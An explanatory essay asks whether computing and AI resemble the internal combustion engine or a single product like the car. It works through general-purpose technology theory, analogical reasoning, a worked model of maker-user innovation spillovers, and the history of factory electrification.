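# Computing compared with the internal combustion engine and with single products

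## The question: is computing more like an engine or more like a product?

People who forecast what computers will change often compare them with an older technology. Some compare computing with a single product, sold for one main use, such as the car or the telephone. Others compare it with a general-purpose technology that many industries use in many ways, such as the internal combustion engine. The comparison they choose determines where they look for changes.

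In 1900, the obvious answer to what the car would replace was the carriage, and coachbuilders, grooms and harness makers had reason to worry. The Ladies' Home Journal (1900), an American magazine, asked experts what the coming century would bring in their own fields. The entry on cars, reproduced in the Long Now Foundation's *100 year old predictions from 1900*, includes the forecast that automobiles "will have been substituted for every horse vehicle now known". It lists hay-wagons, ploughs, harrows, sleighs and hearses. Much of the forecast came true, but horses already pulled nearly everything on the list.

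If we ask what the engine will change, the answer includes farms, ships, war and flight as well as the carriage. Flight would not have appeared on a list of the jobs that horses did. According to the Linda Hall Library's *History of Technology*, internal combustion engines took over most of the steam engine's work and also made new machines possible, such as heavier-than-air aircraft. *The Internal Combustion Engine*, an encyclopedia article, also lists power generation among the engine's uses. An essay in the magazine Boston Review points out that in the early days the same petrol engine might go into a horseless carriage, a tractor or an aeroplane, and that an engine which drives a tractor can also drive a tank.

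### The terms, and where they came from

The term "general-purpose technology" seems to come from two economists, Timothy Bresnahan of Stanford and Manuel Trajtenberg of Tel Aviv University. Their paper, *General Purpose Technologies: "Engines of Growth?"*, circulated as a working paper in 1992 and appeared in the *Journal of Econometrics* in 1995. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992) complained that economists had known for decades that technical change drives growth, yet used models that could not distinguish the arrival of the microprocessor from that of "yet another electronic gadget". Economic historians, meanwhile, often wrote about a few inventions, such as the steam engine and electricity, as if these had moved whole economies. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg wanted to know what in the nature of those inventions could give them such an effect.

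A general-purpose technology is one that people use across most of the economy, that keeps improving, and that makes further inventions possible in the industries that use it. Economists have turned this into formal criteria, though they do not all use the same ones. A user industry buys the technology as an input and innovates with it, which a household that buys a telephone does not do. Banks were among the earliest user industries, as Bresnahan and Trajtenberg note. They bought mainframe computers, wrote most of the software for processing transactions themselves, and changed their own procedures to suit.

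*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the light bulb with the dynamo. Cheap bulbs helped people at work see better and have fewer accidents, so output per hour rose as workplaces installed them. Once every workplace had them, output per hour stayed at its higher level, but the bulb no longer added to its growth. The dynamo, which turns mechanical energy into electricity, saved energy at first. It also freed factory owners from the belts that had carried power to their machines, which let them lay out the factory differently, a second invention with its own gains. A later version of the work, *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026), calls inventions like the light bulb "discrete innovations".

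The line between the two kinds is less clear than the examples suggest. Baily and his co-authors concede that the light bulb was not purely an end point, since demand for lighting led to central power stations. Their table of general-purpose technologies, adapted from the economists Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar, lists the internal combustion engine, the motor vehicle and the computer as separate entries, so the car, the stock example of a single product, is also a general-purpose technology. It can be both because "single product" describes a way of reasoning about an invention at least as much as it describes the invention. A forecaster who asks only what the car will replace is treating it as a single product, with one use and one predecessor, while someone who asks how shops and suburbs will change once most families own a car is treating it as something others build on.

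Most of these forecasts are about disruption, the loss of position by established firms, jobs or ways of working when a new technology spreads. The management scholar Clayton Christensen used "disruptive innovation" more narrowly, for a cheaper and at first worse product that starts at the bottom of a market and moves up. Most writers use the broader sense. Baily and colleagues, for example, give two signs that AI has disrupted the information sector. The share of job postings there that mention AI skills rose from 10 per cent in 2021 to 31 per cent in May 2026, and growth in demand for programmers slowed noticeably after ChatGPT appeared. The change in job postings shows that work is changing, but only the slowdown in demand hints that anyone is losing position.

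People in technology took up the economists' term "general purpose technology" partly because it answers the awkward question of what AI is for. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who has long taught machine learning at Stanford, said in a talk there that it is almost hard to say what electricity is good for, because it has so many uses, and that the same is true of AI (STVP, *The Near Future of AI*, 2024). The term also groups a new technology with highly regarded earlier ones. Syverson, in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, gives the internal combustion engine, electricity and the computer as examples and calls AI "plausibly the newest". Official bodies use the term too. *Is Generative AI a General Purpose Technology?*, a study from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, finds "considerable potential" that generative AI is one. It is clearer to write the term out, because the economists'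 abbreviation, GPT, is by coincidence also the name of the kind of language model behind ChatGPT.

Calling AI a general-purpose technology is also attractive because it could explain why AI is visibly in use but barely shows up in national statistics. Columbia Business School reports that Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist, has suggested this gap is evidence that general-purpose technologies take time to work through complex systems. He may well be right, but a technology that was never going to matter much would also barely show up, so the gap cannot show which kind of technology AI is. We need other evidence that AI is a general-purpose technology before the label can explain the delay.

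### How an argument by analogy works

Calling computing "like the engine" is the first half of an argument by analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out this kind of argument in three steps: a known case (the "source") is like a new case (the "target") in certain respects; the source has some further feature; therefore the target has that feature too, or one like it. The similarities never make the conclusion certain, but they give it some support, which may be strong or negligible.

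Here are the two comparisons in that form:

| | Comparison with the car | Comparison with the engine |
|---|---|---|
| Known case | The car | The internal combustion engine |
| New case | Computing | Computing |
| Shared feature | Does an existing job better or more cheaply | Supplies one basic operation that many industries can build into their own work |
| Feature carried over | Losses fall on whoever did that job before | Change turns up in many industries, including some that are new |

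Counting likenesses is not a sound way to judge such arguments, because a likeness can be real and still have no bearing on the conclusion. The encyclopedia's example, from the philosopher Peter Achinstein, compares swans with line segments. "Has the same colour as", said of swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with", said of line segments. Swans of the same colour are often found in groups, but it would be absurd to conclude that congruent line segments are too.

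The philosopher Paul Bartha offers a better test, which has two parts. In the known case, there must be a clear connection between the shared features and the feature carried over to the new case. In the new case, there must be no critical difference that would break that connection. For engines, the connection is that they spread to farms, ships and aircraft because each had a use for rotary motion from a light machine. If many industries have a similar use for what a computer does, the inference has some support. It doesn't matter that an engine is hot and oily and a microchip is not. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines analogy as the same system of relations holding across different things, whether or not the things themselves are alike.

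Comparisons usually fail the second half of the test. Physicists learned a good deal about heat by treating it as a flowing fluid, but later found that heat is not conserved, while conservation is central to the theory of fluid flow. The philosopher Mary Hesse held that this essential difference made the analogy unacceptable. The encyclopedia's reply to her general rule, and the point that matters most for computing, is that which differences count as essential depends on the conclusion being argued for. A box differs from a rectangle in many essential ways, but the fact that a square encloses the most area of any rectangle with a given perimeter is still a good reason to suspect that a cube encloses the most volume of any box with a given surface area.

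Analogies also steer attention, for better or worse. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought of atoms as little tuning forks, so they searched the light that atoms give off for the patterns of a vibrating fork. Quantum theory later provided the true explanation, which was entirely different. Similarly, a forecaster who compares computing to the car will look for something that computing will replace, as the car replaced the horse.

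### What the comparison is for

If what is essential varies with the argument, then "is computing like the engine?" has no answer until someone says what the answer is for. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made two different comparisons in the same year. In a set of policy proposals in January, OpenAI (2025) likened AI to the car. It argued that Britain had stunted its car industry with the Red Flag Act of 1865, which required a person with a flag to walk ahead of each vehicle and limited it to four miles an hour, while American officials built roads. In July, writing about the economy, OpenAI (2025) put AI beside "the wheel, the engine, electricity, the transistor". The two comparisons don't contradict each other, because the first was about rules and the second about growth. But each was also convenient for OpenAI, and the first is weaker than it sounds, because the Act came some twenty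 years before the first petrol cars and Parliament had steam-driven road vehicles in mind.

Forecasters and policymakers ask four things of these comparisons, and an analogy that serves for one may fail for the next.

The two comparisons lead to different ways of forecasting which industries a technology will affect. A forecaster using the car comparison looks for the job that people do now and asks who does it. With the engine comparison, the forecaster looks for the basic operation and asks who could use it, which is harder because the users may not know. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg observe that accounting already looked like computing when the integrated circuit arrived, but hardly anyone would have said the same of mixing fuel and air for a car engine. The wider search also makes forecasts vaguer. A forecast that every industry will change can hardly be wrong, but it is little help to someone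 deciding which industry to train for.

A forecaster can estimate when something like a light bulb will have its effects by tracking how many workplaces still lack one. Purchase counts are much less useful for predicting the timing when users must first redesign their own work, as factory owners did around electric power.

Investors mostly want to know which firms will win, and knowing that computing affects everything doesn't tell them. An investor who thinks of computing as a car will look for the best carmaker, while one who thinks of it as an engine has to ask whether the money goes to the engine's maker or to the firms that build tractors and aeroplanes around it. The owner of an operating system can also keep some control over what others build on it, a problem that hardly arose for a tractor maker who had bought an engine in 1900. The Boston Review essay discusses a proposal by the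 legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain that Microsoft should be free to keep its Xbox games console closed, but should not put up barriers to outside developers' software once it has let them in.

The last purpose is deciding what rules make sense, and people who accept the same comparison can still disagree about that. In a statement for a US Senate forum, Ng argued that lawmakers should regulate applications, such as a blender or an electric car, rather than the technology inside them, such as an electric motor. His reason was that lawmakers can say what they want from a car, but a motor has so many uses that it is hard to regulate on its own. *Blenders Versus Bombs* uses the same motor example to argue against a proposed AI law in California, and adds that the motor might also go into a dialysis machine or a guided bomb.

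*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) lends this some support by comparing computers with toasters. A toaster cannot design a biological weapon because it can do little besides make toast. A computer can do many things, and there is no reliable way to rule out every harmful one without destroying the flexibility that makes it useful. So no single technical block or law will work in every setting. But because nobody can list every use in advance and write a rule for each, there is also an argument for some rules on the technology itself. Governments already regulate engines this way, by setting exhaust limits that they must meet.

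Copyright lawyers have had the same difficulty with generative AI, which can resemble a search engine, a website, a library or an author. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) warns against settling on any one of these comparisons early, because each leaves out similarities that another would reveal.

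## What makes a technology general-purpose

If we expect computing to spread as the engine did because both are general-purpose technologies, we need a way to tell which inventions are general-purpose. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg gave three criteria: wide use, continuing improvement and innovational complementarity. Most economists still use some version of these criteria, but they disagree about what else to require. Under one influential definition, the car qualifies as well as the engine.

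### The three criteria

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg picture the technologies of any period as a tree, with a handful of basic ones at the top and many products and industries below that use them. A technology belongs at the top if it performs a generic function, meaning one basic operation that a large share of products and production systems need or could use. Wide use, in their sense, therefore includes possible uses as well as present ones.

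The second criterion is continuing improvement. Makers learn to perform the generic function better or more cheaply, which lowers costs for existing users and attracts industries that could not afford the technology before. An integrated circuit held a handful of components in the early 1960s, more than a hundred thousand in the early 1980s and a million by the early 1990s.

The third criterion, innovational complementarity, means that improving a technology raises the return on its users' own research, and that research raises the return on improving the technology. Rosenberg and Trajtenberg (2001) treat this criterion as decisive in *A General Purpose Technology at Work*. They think a technology with only a small cost advantage over its nearest rival may qualify if it prompts further invention among its buyers, but large savings alone are not enough.

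The criteria have changed little in thirty years. *AI and the Economy* (2026) gives the same three, slightly reworded, and counts the steam engine, electricity, the internal combustion engine, computers and the internet as separate examples. Baily and colleagues also use these criteria, but distinguish a second group, which they call inventions of methods of invention. Their example is the compound microscope, which makes research more efficient. They place generative AI in both groups. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg had noticed something similar in hybrid corn, which the economist Zvi Griliches described in 1957 as a method of breeding better corn for particular localities. They thought this was close to their own idea of a general-purpose technology, but general only within farming rather than across the economy.

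### Finding the generic function

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg take the generic function of steam engines and electric motors to be continuous rotary motion. Machines can make a great many goods by turning a shaft. This was hard to foresee because sewing by hand looks nothing like turning a wheel, and neither does much polishing and cutting. Rosenberg and Trajtenberg call it "an extraordinary coincidence" that the same motion can sew cloth, lift people and cool a room.

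For electronics, the generic function is binary logic, which combines signals that have only two values. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg argue that we can break down the workings of almost any machine into steps that turn an input into a desired result. A traditional watch turns the force of a spring into a display of the time. A washing machine turns the motion of a motor into a sequence of movements, with valves opening and closing at the right moments. Circuits made of on-off elements can perform or imitate most of these steps.

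Replacing a mechanical device with binary logic is often wasteful, because the electronic version needs far more parts. A 1975 electronics textbook, which Bresnahan and Trajtenberg quote at length, explains why binary logic won anyway. Clock gears come in many sizes and tooth counts, so no one gear sells in enormous numbers. The electronic equivalent of the gears that slow a clock down is a chain of identical circuits, each of which halves the speed, and a computer or a tape unit can use exactly the same circuit. Binary logic could in principle have replaced gears much earlier, but it became worthwhile only when makers produced this standard part in vast quantities and its price fell so far that the extra parts no longer mattered.

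That is why a circuit could take over the mixing of fuel and air in a car engine, their example of a job that hardly anyone would once have called "computing". The mixing is a calculation if it is described as a rule that turns measurements into a quantity of fuel, but mechanics had no reason to describe it that way while only a carburettor could do the job. A forecaster who asked car makers about their computing needs at that time would have heard about payroll, not fuel mixing.

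In *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey side with the historians who reject the rotary motion example. The first steam engines moved up and down, and people had known for centuries how to convert that kind of motion into rotation and back. The paper adds that one could just as well say that steam supplied power that did not depend on location.

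Rosenberg and Trajtenberg concede that early steam engines, including Thomas Newcomen's, moved up and down, but point out that the vast majority since James Watt's have involved rotary motion, at least outside mining. That settles the point about dates but not which function mattered, because waterwheels already gave rotary motion to mills on good rivers. Steam added the freedom to build mills elsewhere.

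Rosenberg and Trajtenberg studied the Corliss engine, the dominant design for large stationary steam engines in the United States in the late nineteenth century. They compared the locations of more than 4,000 water-powered sites with those of Corliss engine buyers, using a list that George Corliss gave Congress in 1869 when he asked it to extend his patents. Unlike waterwheels, the engines clustered in towns and cities. Population grew faster between 1870 and 1900 in counties that had more of the engines, but water-powered industry had no such link with growth. In Rosenberg and Trajtenberg's account, the engine's smoother running and lower fuel use mattered because they made it worthwhile for factories to move away from rivers.

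The dispute matters to forecasters because where they should look depends on the answer. If steam's generic function is to supply rotary motion, they should look for handwork that a turning shaft could do. If it is to supply power anywhere, they should look for industries stuck in inconvenient places. Both searches would have found something. Bekar and colleagues leave the generic function out of their definition, partly because many ordinary technologies have one too and partly to avoid arguments like this one. That is sensible for classifying inventions. For prediction, though, the generic function is the most useful part of the theory, since forecasters can at least use it to decide what to look for, and it may be wise to try several descriptions of it.

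### Six characteristics and two definitions

Bekar and colleagues list six characteristics instead of three criteria. They show how to apply the list with two examples, electricity, which almost everyone accepts as general-purpose, and the three-masted sailing ship, which some of their readers do not accept.

| Characteristic | Electricity | Three-masted sailing ship |
|---|---|---|
| Develops together with the technologies that support it | Dynamos, transformers, transmission lines | Sails, rigging, hulls, navigation, marine insurance |
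| Makes many later inventions possible | A separate motor for each factory machine, household appliances, computers | New ways to raise money for risky voyages, large ports and warehouses |
| Some of those inventions transform the economy, politics or society | The assembly line, then the family car and the suburb | Global trade, European colonies, a shift of business from the Mediterranean to the Atlantic |
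| Has no close substitute | Nothing else could run a computer or an electron microscope | Nothing else served for ocean voyages until the iron steamship |
| Has a wide array of applications | A city-wide power cut stops most activity | Freight, passengers, war, messages, exploration |
| Starts crude and grows more complex | Powered the telegraph long before it powered factories | Grew out of earlier ships such as the Portuguese caravel |

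The list keeps wide use and continuing improvement, and divides complementarity among the first three rows. It adds the requirement that there be no close substitute. The three economists deliberately left out productivity growth because they want to treat it as a possible result of a general-purpose technology, not as part of the definition.

Bekar and his co-authors then compress the list into two definitions. The narrower one requires that a general-purpose technology "has many uses" across most of the economy. The broader one requires that it "is widely used" across most of the economy, even if it has only one use. Both also require that the technology keeps evolving and leads to many further inventions among its users. Electricity meets the narrower definition. The broader one also includes the printing press, the railway, the sailing ship, the aeroplane and the motor vehicle. They prefer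 the broader definition, partly because they want to study how several such technologies interact, and a strict definition leaves at most one per era.

The car can be both a single product and a general-purpose technology because nearly every industry needs its one use, moving people and things. The engine can also be a general-purpose technology, so classifying computing as one doesn't settle whether it is more like the car or the engine.

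The economic historian Joel Mokyr thinks single products do not belong in the same category as computing and the internal combustion engine. In his review of *Economic Transformations*, an earlier book by the same three economists, Mokyr (2006) accepts internal combustion engines as "rather obvious" members. Electric power and microprocessors also seem to him to belong, because they are direct inputs into the production of many other goods. But he argues that a ship or a printing press produces only one final output, even if that output has many uses. He concludes that the economists have confused inputs that have many uses with outputs that have many uses.

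Mokyr's distinction between the engine and the car is real, and it is close to the one forecasters are looking for. Manufacturers build engines into new machines, but hardly anyone puts a car inside another product. The difference is too weak, though, to exclude the car from general-purpose technologies. A factory that receives its steel by lorry uses road transport as an input, just as it uses electric motors, and the car's users had plenty to invent without taking the car apart. The distinction is more useful for predicting where later inventions will appear. Those that follow from the engine will be inside new products, and those that follow from the car will be in how people arrange towns and businesses.

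### Hard cases

Wide use is a flawed test of whether a technology is general-purpose, because some very ordinary objects pass it. Mokyr points out that the screw goes into almost any mechanical device but is missing from the list of general-purpose technologies, and he asks why the ball-bearing, the pulley and the lever are missing too. The economic historian Alexander Field makes the same objection using the felt-tip pen, which has many uses but is only slightly better than what people wrote with before.

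Bekar and colleagues use the fourth characteristic to exclude both the pen and the screw. People can list every use of a felt-tip pen, and something else would work nearly as well for each. Bekar and colleagues treat the lever differently, by separating technologies from general-purpose principles. Mechanical advantage, the idea that a long arm multiplies force, is a principle behind many technologies, while knowing how to make a lever is a technology. By the same reasoning, binary logic is a principle, and knowing how to build a circuit that uses it is a technology.

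Cave, Waterson and Battisti (2023), in *Economic Impact of Significant New Deployment of Infrastructure*, drop the requirement that there be no close substitute. They argue that almost everything people regard as general-purpose has substitutes, if imperfect ones. Everyone accepts electricity as general-purpose, yet in the 1930s the gas and electricity industries fought hard over the household market. Their own criteria include that the technology make its users' other inputs, including their workers' skills, more productive.

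Both sides are right about electricity, because they have different uses in mind. Gas can heat a room or cook a meal, but it cannot run a radio. The requirement works better as a measure of degree than as a pass-or-fail test. Bekar and his co-authors suggest measuring it by imagining that electricity is removed and everyone switches to the next best thing. Letters and semaphore could partly replace the telephone, but nothing could replace the internet. The number of technologies that would disappear is a rough gauge of how general electricity has become, whereas removing felt-tip pens would eliminate almost nothing else.

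Field cites the cotton gin, a machine that separates cotton fibre from the seeds, as a single-purpose invention that arguably had large effects on total factor productivity (the part of output growth not explained by more labour or capital) and on much else. Bekar and his co-authors agree, since nothing in their theory prevents a single-purpose invention from having some of the same effects as a general-purpose technology. Whether an invention is general-purpose is therefore no guide to how much it matters to an economy and the people in it.

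The laser, by contrast, has all six characteristics, according to Bekar and colleagues. Astronomers, hospitals and shops use it, and it has made many new things possible. Yet its arrival barely affected the economy as a whole, which they attribute to the laser fitting into the economy as it already was. A supermarket could put a laser scanner at each till and otherwise stay much the same, whereas electricity eventually led factory owners to rearrange the whole building.

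Some economists would exclude the laser for that reason. Bekar and his co-authors quote Boyan Jovanovic and Peter Rousseau, who require a general-purpose technology to be important enough to have "a protracted aggregate impact". A good objection is that if we admit only technologies that had large effects on the whole economy, we can never ask whether general-purpose technologies always have them. Still, the laser is an awkward example for Bekar and his co-authors, because their third characteristic requires later inventions that transform the economy or society. The best candidate for such an invention is probably fibre-optic cable, which carries internet traffic as pulses of laser light, but that makes the laser look like a supporting part of another technology. If the laser does qualify, it shows that a general-purpose technology need not be disruptive, because it can be used everywhere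 and still put few established firms out of business.

Bekar and his co-authors judge that the computer was clearly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one in 1990, but that nobody can name the year it changed. What people meant by "computer" had also changed. Someone who described it in 1950 as a fast calculating machine, a single product with a narrow market, would have been right, and would have gone badly wrong only by assuming the description would stay true. The internet also began with specific uses and surprised people by spreading. Other technologies don't get past their early promise. Hydrogen fuel cells had much of the potential to become general-purpose, but at the time of their review nobody had made the cells efficient enough for most industries to want them.

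It is also unclear whether the internet should be counted separately from the computer. The historians Paul David and Gavin Wright worried in 1999 that lists of general-purpose technologies had grown so long that the concept might be "getting out of hand", and that some entries might be parts of a deeper breakthrough. The same question applies to the internal combustion engine and the motor vehicle, since most motor vehicles have contained such an engine. If the internet was a new general-purpose technology, it should have started a fresh round of invention among its users, with its own delays, but if it was a later stage of computing, much of the groundwork was already in place.

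### Field's objection, and the reply

Alexander Field criticizes the category in a chapter on general-purpose technologies in *A great leap forward* (2011), his book on American growth during the Depression. His main objection is that they are hard to tell apart from inventions that were simply important. He also doubts that steam, electricity and information technology have histories similar enough to be grouped together. And he accuses the theorists of getting some of the history wrong. They gave the dynamo the main credit for electrification, though engineers had been developing dynamos for decades. Field considers the steam turbine the critical step for commercial electric power.

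Field bases his scepticism on evidence from the 1930s. Rhode (2011), in a review of Field's book, explains that Americans outside farming and government worked about the same number of hours in 1941 as in 1929, with slightly less capital, yet produced 33 to 40 per cent more. By Field's figures, total factor productivity grew faster in those years than in any other period on record. None of the technologies that economists usually call general-purpose was especially prominent at the time. Field attributes the growth to corporate research, which had matured, and to better roads, which let lorries work together with the railways.

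The roads complicate this argument. Better roads raised productivity because there were motor vehicles to drive on them, and motor vehicles are general-purpose on the broader definition. A defender of the category could therefore credit it with part of the productivity growth of the 1930s. But the defender should be wary of this claim, because a long enough list of general-purpose technologies will include one behind the growth of any decade.

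Nuvolari, in *Understanding successive industrial revolutions*, agrees with Field. The list of general-purpose technologies began with steam, electricity and information technology, and has grown to include the water wheel, the factory system and chemical engineering. Nuvolari argues that even steam was not one technology. Newcomen and Watt built low-pressure engines. The high-pressure engines that emerged at the start of the nineteenth century looked much the same but relied on a different body of knowledge, and some engineers resisted the idea of them. Engines for mines, factories and steamships then developed largely separately, and improvements made for one use often failed in another. On this account, no single steam engine spread from industry to industry, which makes it harder to predict the spread of computing from the spread of steam.

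Bekar and colleagues have three main replies. The first is that generality is a matter of degree. Economists find the terms "monopoly" and "competitive industry" useful even though the number of firms in an industry can be anything from one to very many. The second is that a test for close substitutes removes trivial cases like the pen. The third is that we should identify these technologies by how they work and what they connect to, not by what happened to the economy afterwards, so the concept isn't refuted by a decade of fast growth without such a technology, or by a laser that caused no upheaval. They agree that no single device, the dynamo included, was the critical invention. In their view the general-purpose technology is the whole evolving body of knowledge about generating and distributing electricity.

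The point about degree seems right, since many useful categories have unclear boundaries and electricity clearly belongs in this one. The reply about different histories is weaker. Bekar and his co-authors say that every theory ignores some differences, and that the category has proved useful in models of economic growth. That may be enough for a theorist, but a forecaster needs to know whether the ignored differences would change the forecast, and Nuvolari's account of steam suggests that they could.

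Defining the category by how a technology works also makes it hard to check which technologies belong. Petralia (2018) reports no clear consensus on how to identify them. In 2004, the economists Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas tried to do it for electricity by looking at which later patents cited electrical ones. The citations came from a narrower range of fields than citations of some other patents, such as chemical ones, so they concluded that electricity did not fit the usual definitions. Bekar and his co-authors answer, convincingly, that nobody who patents a vacuum cleaner cites electricity, because everyone takes it for granted, and that many elements of the redesigned factory were never patented. But they also argue that evidence can show that a technology is general-purpose but can hardly ever show that it isn't, because failing to find evidence doesn't prove that none exists. They make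 an exception for things like the pen, whose uses we can list. They also allow that a claim becomes dubious if nobody can find all six characteristics, but a classification that evidence can so rarely rule out is a poor basis for a prediction.

Even in a favourable case, the most distinctive criterion is hard to confirm. Rosenberg and Trajtenberg searched hard for proof that the Corliss engine had led to improvements in the industries that used it. They found repeated claims that its steadier motion let textile mills move from coarse cloth to finer yarns, and some evidence suggesting it led to better mill designs, but no "smoking gun". They still believed the effect was real, but based their analysis on the location of industry instead.

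Field is right that the label adds little on its own. We cannot use it to predict how large an invention's effects will be, as the cotton gin shows, or whether they will be disruptive, as the laser shows. Nor can we use it to predict who will gain. Ristuccia and Solomou (2014), in *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?*, found that the productivity gains from electric power varied widely between countries and between industries. The individual characteristics are more informative. A forecaster can investigate, separately for computing and for the engine, whether the technology has close substitutes, whether it is still getting cheaper and whether its users must reorganize their work around it, and the answers may differ.

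## Why users must innovate too, and why that takes time

Buying a computer or an electric motor is usually quick, but the buyer then has to work out what to do with it, and may have to redesign a product, retrain staff or rebuild a factory before the purchase pays for itself. Economists call spending on these changes complementary investment. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg built a mathematical model in which the makers and users of a general-purpose technology depend on each other's research, and concluded that both will usually do too little of it. The model helps explain why gains can be slow to arrive, but measuring the delay requires evidence from factories and offices.

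### The model

The model has one maker and many user industries. The maker chooses the quality of the technology, z, which for a microprocessor would include its speed and number of transistors. Each user chooses the level of its own technology, T, which for a company that builds personal computers would include how fast the finished machine runs. Both sides pay for research, and each improvement costs more than the last.

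The model assumes innovational complementarity, meaning that an extra unit of T is worth more to a user when z is higher (the user's gain has a positive cross-derivative in z and T). A better chip therefore gives the computer company a reason to spend more on design. Better computers increase chip sales, which gives the chip maker a reason to improve the chip again. The two sides keep responding until neither can gain by changing its own choice alone, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. There may be several equilibria. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg analyze the best one, so their result doesn't depend on everyone being stuck in a bad one.

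Even the best equilibrium produces too little innovation because of two spillovers, or benefits that go to people who did not pay for them. The first is between the maker and each user. Each pays the whole cost of its own improvements, but a better chip also benefits users, and a better product also increases the maker's chip sales. The second is between users. Transistors went first into hearing aids, then into radios, televisions and computers. Companies in these industries may never deal with each other, but when one buys more transistors, the maker has more reason to improve them, and the others get a better component.

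Some industries also do not adopt the technology at all, because its quality is still too low to make it worthwhile. Their absence shrinks the maker's market, which lowers quality further.

### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose there are two users. A user with technology T and a maker with quality z together produce a gain of z(1 + T), which they split evenly. Reaching T costs the user T²/2, and reaching z costs the maker 2z².

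Each extra unit of T costs the user T and brings the user z/2, because the other half of the gain goes to the maker. The user therefore stops at T = z/2. The maker collects half the gain from each of two users, for a total of z(1 + T). Each extra unit of quality brings the maker 1 + T and costs 4z, so the maker stops at z = (1 + T)/4. Both conditions hold only when z = 2/7 and T = 1/7.

Now suppose one owner runs all three businesses and counts the whole gain. The owner raises T until T = z, and raises z until 2(1 + T) = 4z, which gives z = 1 and T = 1. Quality is three and a half times as high as in the market, and the users' technology is seven times as high.

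If a third user arrives, the maker collects from three customers and stops at z = 3(1 + T)/8. The market then settles at z = 6/13 and T = 3/13.

| | Quality, z | Users' technology, T | Total gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two users, market | 2/7 (0.29) | 1/7 (0.14) | 0.47 |
| Two users, joint optimum | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Three users, market | 6/13 (0.46) | 3/13 (0.23) | 1.20 |
| Three users, joint optimum | 3 | 3 | 4.5 |

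The first two users did nothing to attract the third, but each is about two-thirds better off after costs. The market still falls further short of what is possible, achieving 47 per cent of the best total with two users and only 27 per cent with three. These percentages depend on the invented numbers, but Bresnahan and Trajtenberg argue more generally that failing to coordinate does more harm when more industries use the technology. Markets may therefore leave the most widely used technologies furthest below their potential.

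### What might help

Splitting the gain differently does not solve the problem. If the maker keeps everything, the users have no reason to innovate, and quality rises only to 1/2. If the users keep everything, the maker has no reason to spend anything on quality. With two users, no split in between raises z above 1/2 or T above 1/7. This is why Bresnahan and Trajtenberg do not blame monopoly pricing. They also warn against judging policies that favour chip makers, such as stronger patents or limits on foreign competition, without considering how they affect chip users' incentives.

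If the maker and one of the two users sign a binding contract to choose z and T to maximize their joint profit, quality in the example rises to 6/11. The user who doesn't sign gains more than the two signatories combined. Each user would therefore prefer that the other sign, so perhaps neither will.

A large customer with demanding needs can also start innovation. Many people credit the US Defense Department with building up the American microelectronics industry in the 1950s and 1960s. It would pay well for components that no one could yet make, and it took on part of the risk by promising to buy them. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg think it was a coincidence that this customer was a government, since the Bell telephone system and IBM played a similar role. In the nineteenth century, railways needed better rails and steamships needed boilers that could contain the steam, and other industries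 later benefited from the improved metals.

In a second version of the model, the maker and the users take turns innovating, and each new generation of technology takes a fixed time to develop. The harder it is for each side to foresee the other's next step, the less both innovate, at every step and in the long run, so better information would also increase innovation. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg give the example of computer companies in the early 1990s, which knew roughly when Intel's next processor would arrive and how fast it would be. They could do some design work in advance but couldn't finish until they had the chip. Intel made circuit boards for personal computers at no profit, partly to learn what its future processors should include.

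Innovation takes time partly because the maker and its users take turns responding to each other. In the worked example, a maker whose two users have not innovated starts at z = 1/4. The users respond with T = 1/8, the maker moves to z = 9/32, and z continues towards 2/7. These steps shrink quickly because each side responds only weakly to the other. Stronger complementarity would bring larger gains but take more rounds to reach them, and each round might last years. The model also leaves out much of what happens within a round, which for factories included tearing out the old machinery.

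### How factories took up electric power

The standard historical example is the electrification of American factories. The economic historian Paul David compared the dynamo with the computer in an influential 1990 article and defended the comparison in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000). Edison's first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but at the end of that decade electric motors still supplied less than 0.5 per cent of the mechanical power in American manufacturing. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg report that this share was under 5 per cent around 1900 and over 80 per cent by 1930.

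*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes what the motors replaced. In a typical factory, one steam engine or water wheel turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts and belts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a broken shaft could stop a whole room. Workers had to fill thousands of drip oilers and tighten belts as they stretched. Fire could spread between floors through the holes cut for the belts.

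The first factory owners to buy large electric motors mostly kept all of this. They replaced the steam engine with a motor at the end of the same shafts and left the layout of the factory as it was. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in the 1890s, one motor drove 1,200 looms. This was reasonable, because the shafts were already there and the mill could now use power from a dam upriver.

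The next step was group drive, in which each motor turned a short shaft for a small group of machines. The last was unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor, so owners could arrange machines in the order of the work and do without the shafts. David found that the spread of these smaller motors was strongly associated with the surge in manufacturing productivity between 1919 and 1929. According to Devine's figures, manufacturing output per hour of work rose by about 12 per cent in the ten years to 1919 and by about 72 per cent in the next ten. Output per unit of capital, which had been falling for forty years, began to rise in the 1920s.

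David attributes the lag partly to the overlap between old and new equipment. Group drive added motors to factories that still had shafts and belts, so owners were paying for both. They could save on buildings and equipment only when they redesigned the whole plant. The main technical parts of a general electricity network were also not in place until around 1902 or 1903. The price of power fell by just 1.3 per cent a year in the decade before that, then by 6.8 per cent a year over the next decade. Some of the forty-year delay was therefore a wait for cheap electricity rather than a failure by factory owners to see its uses.

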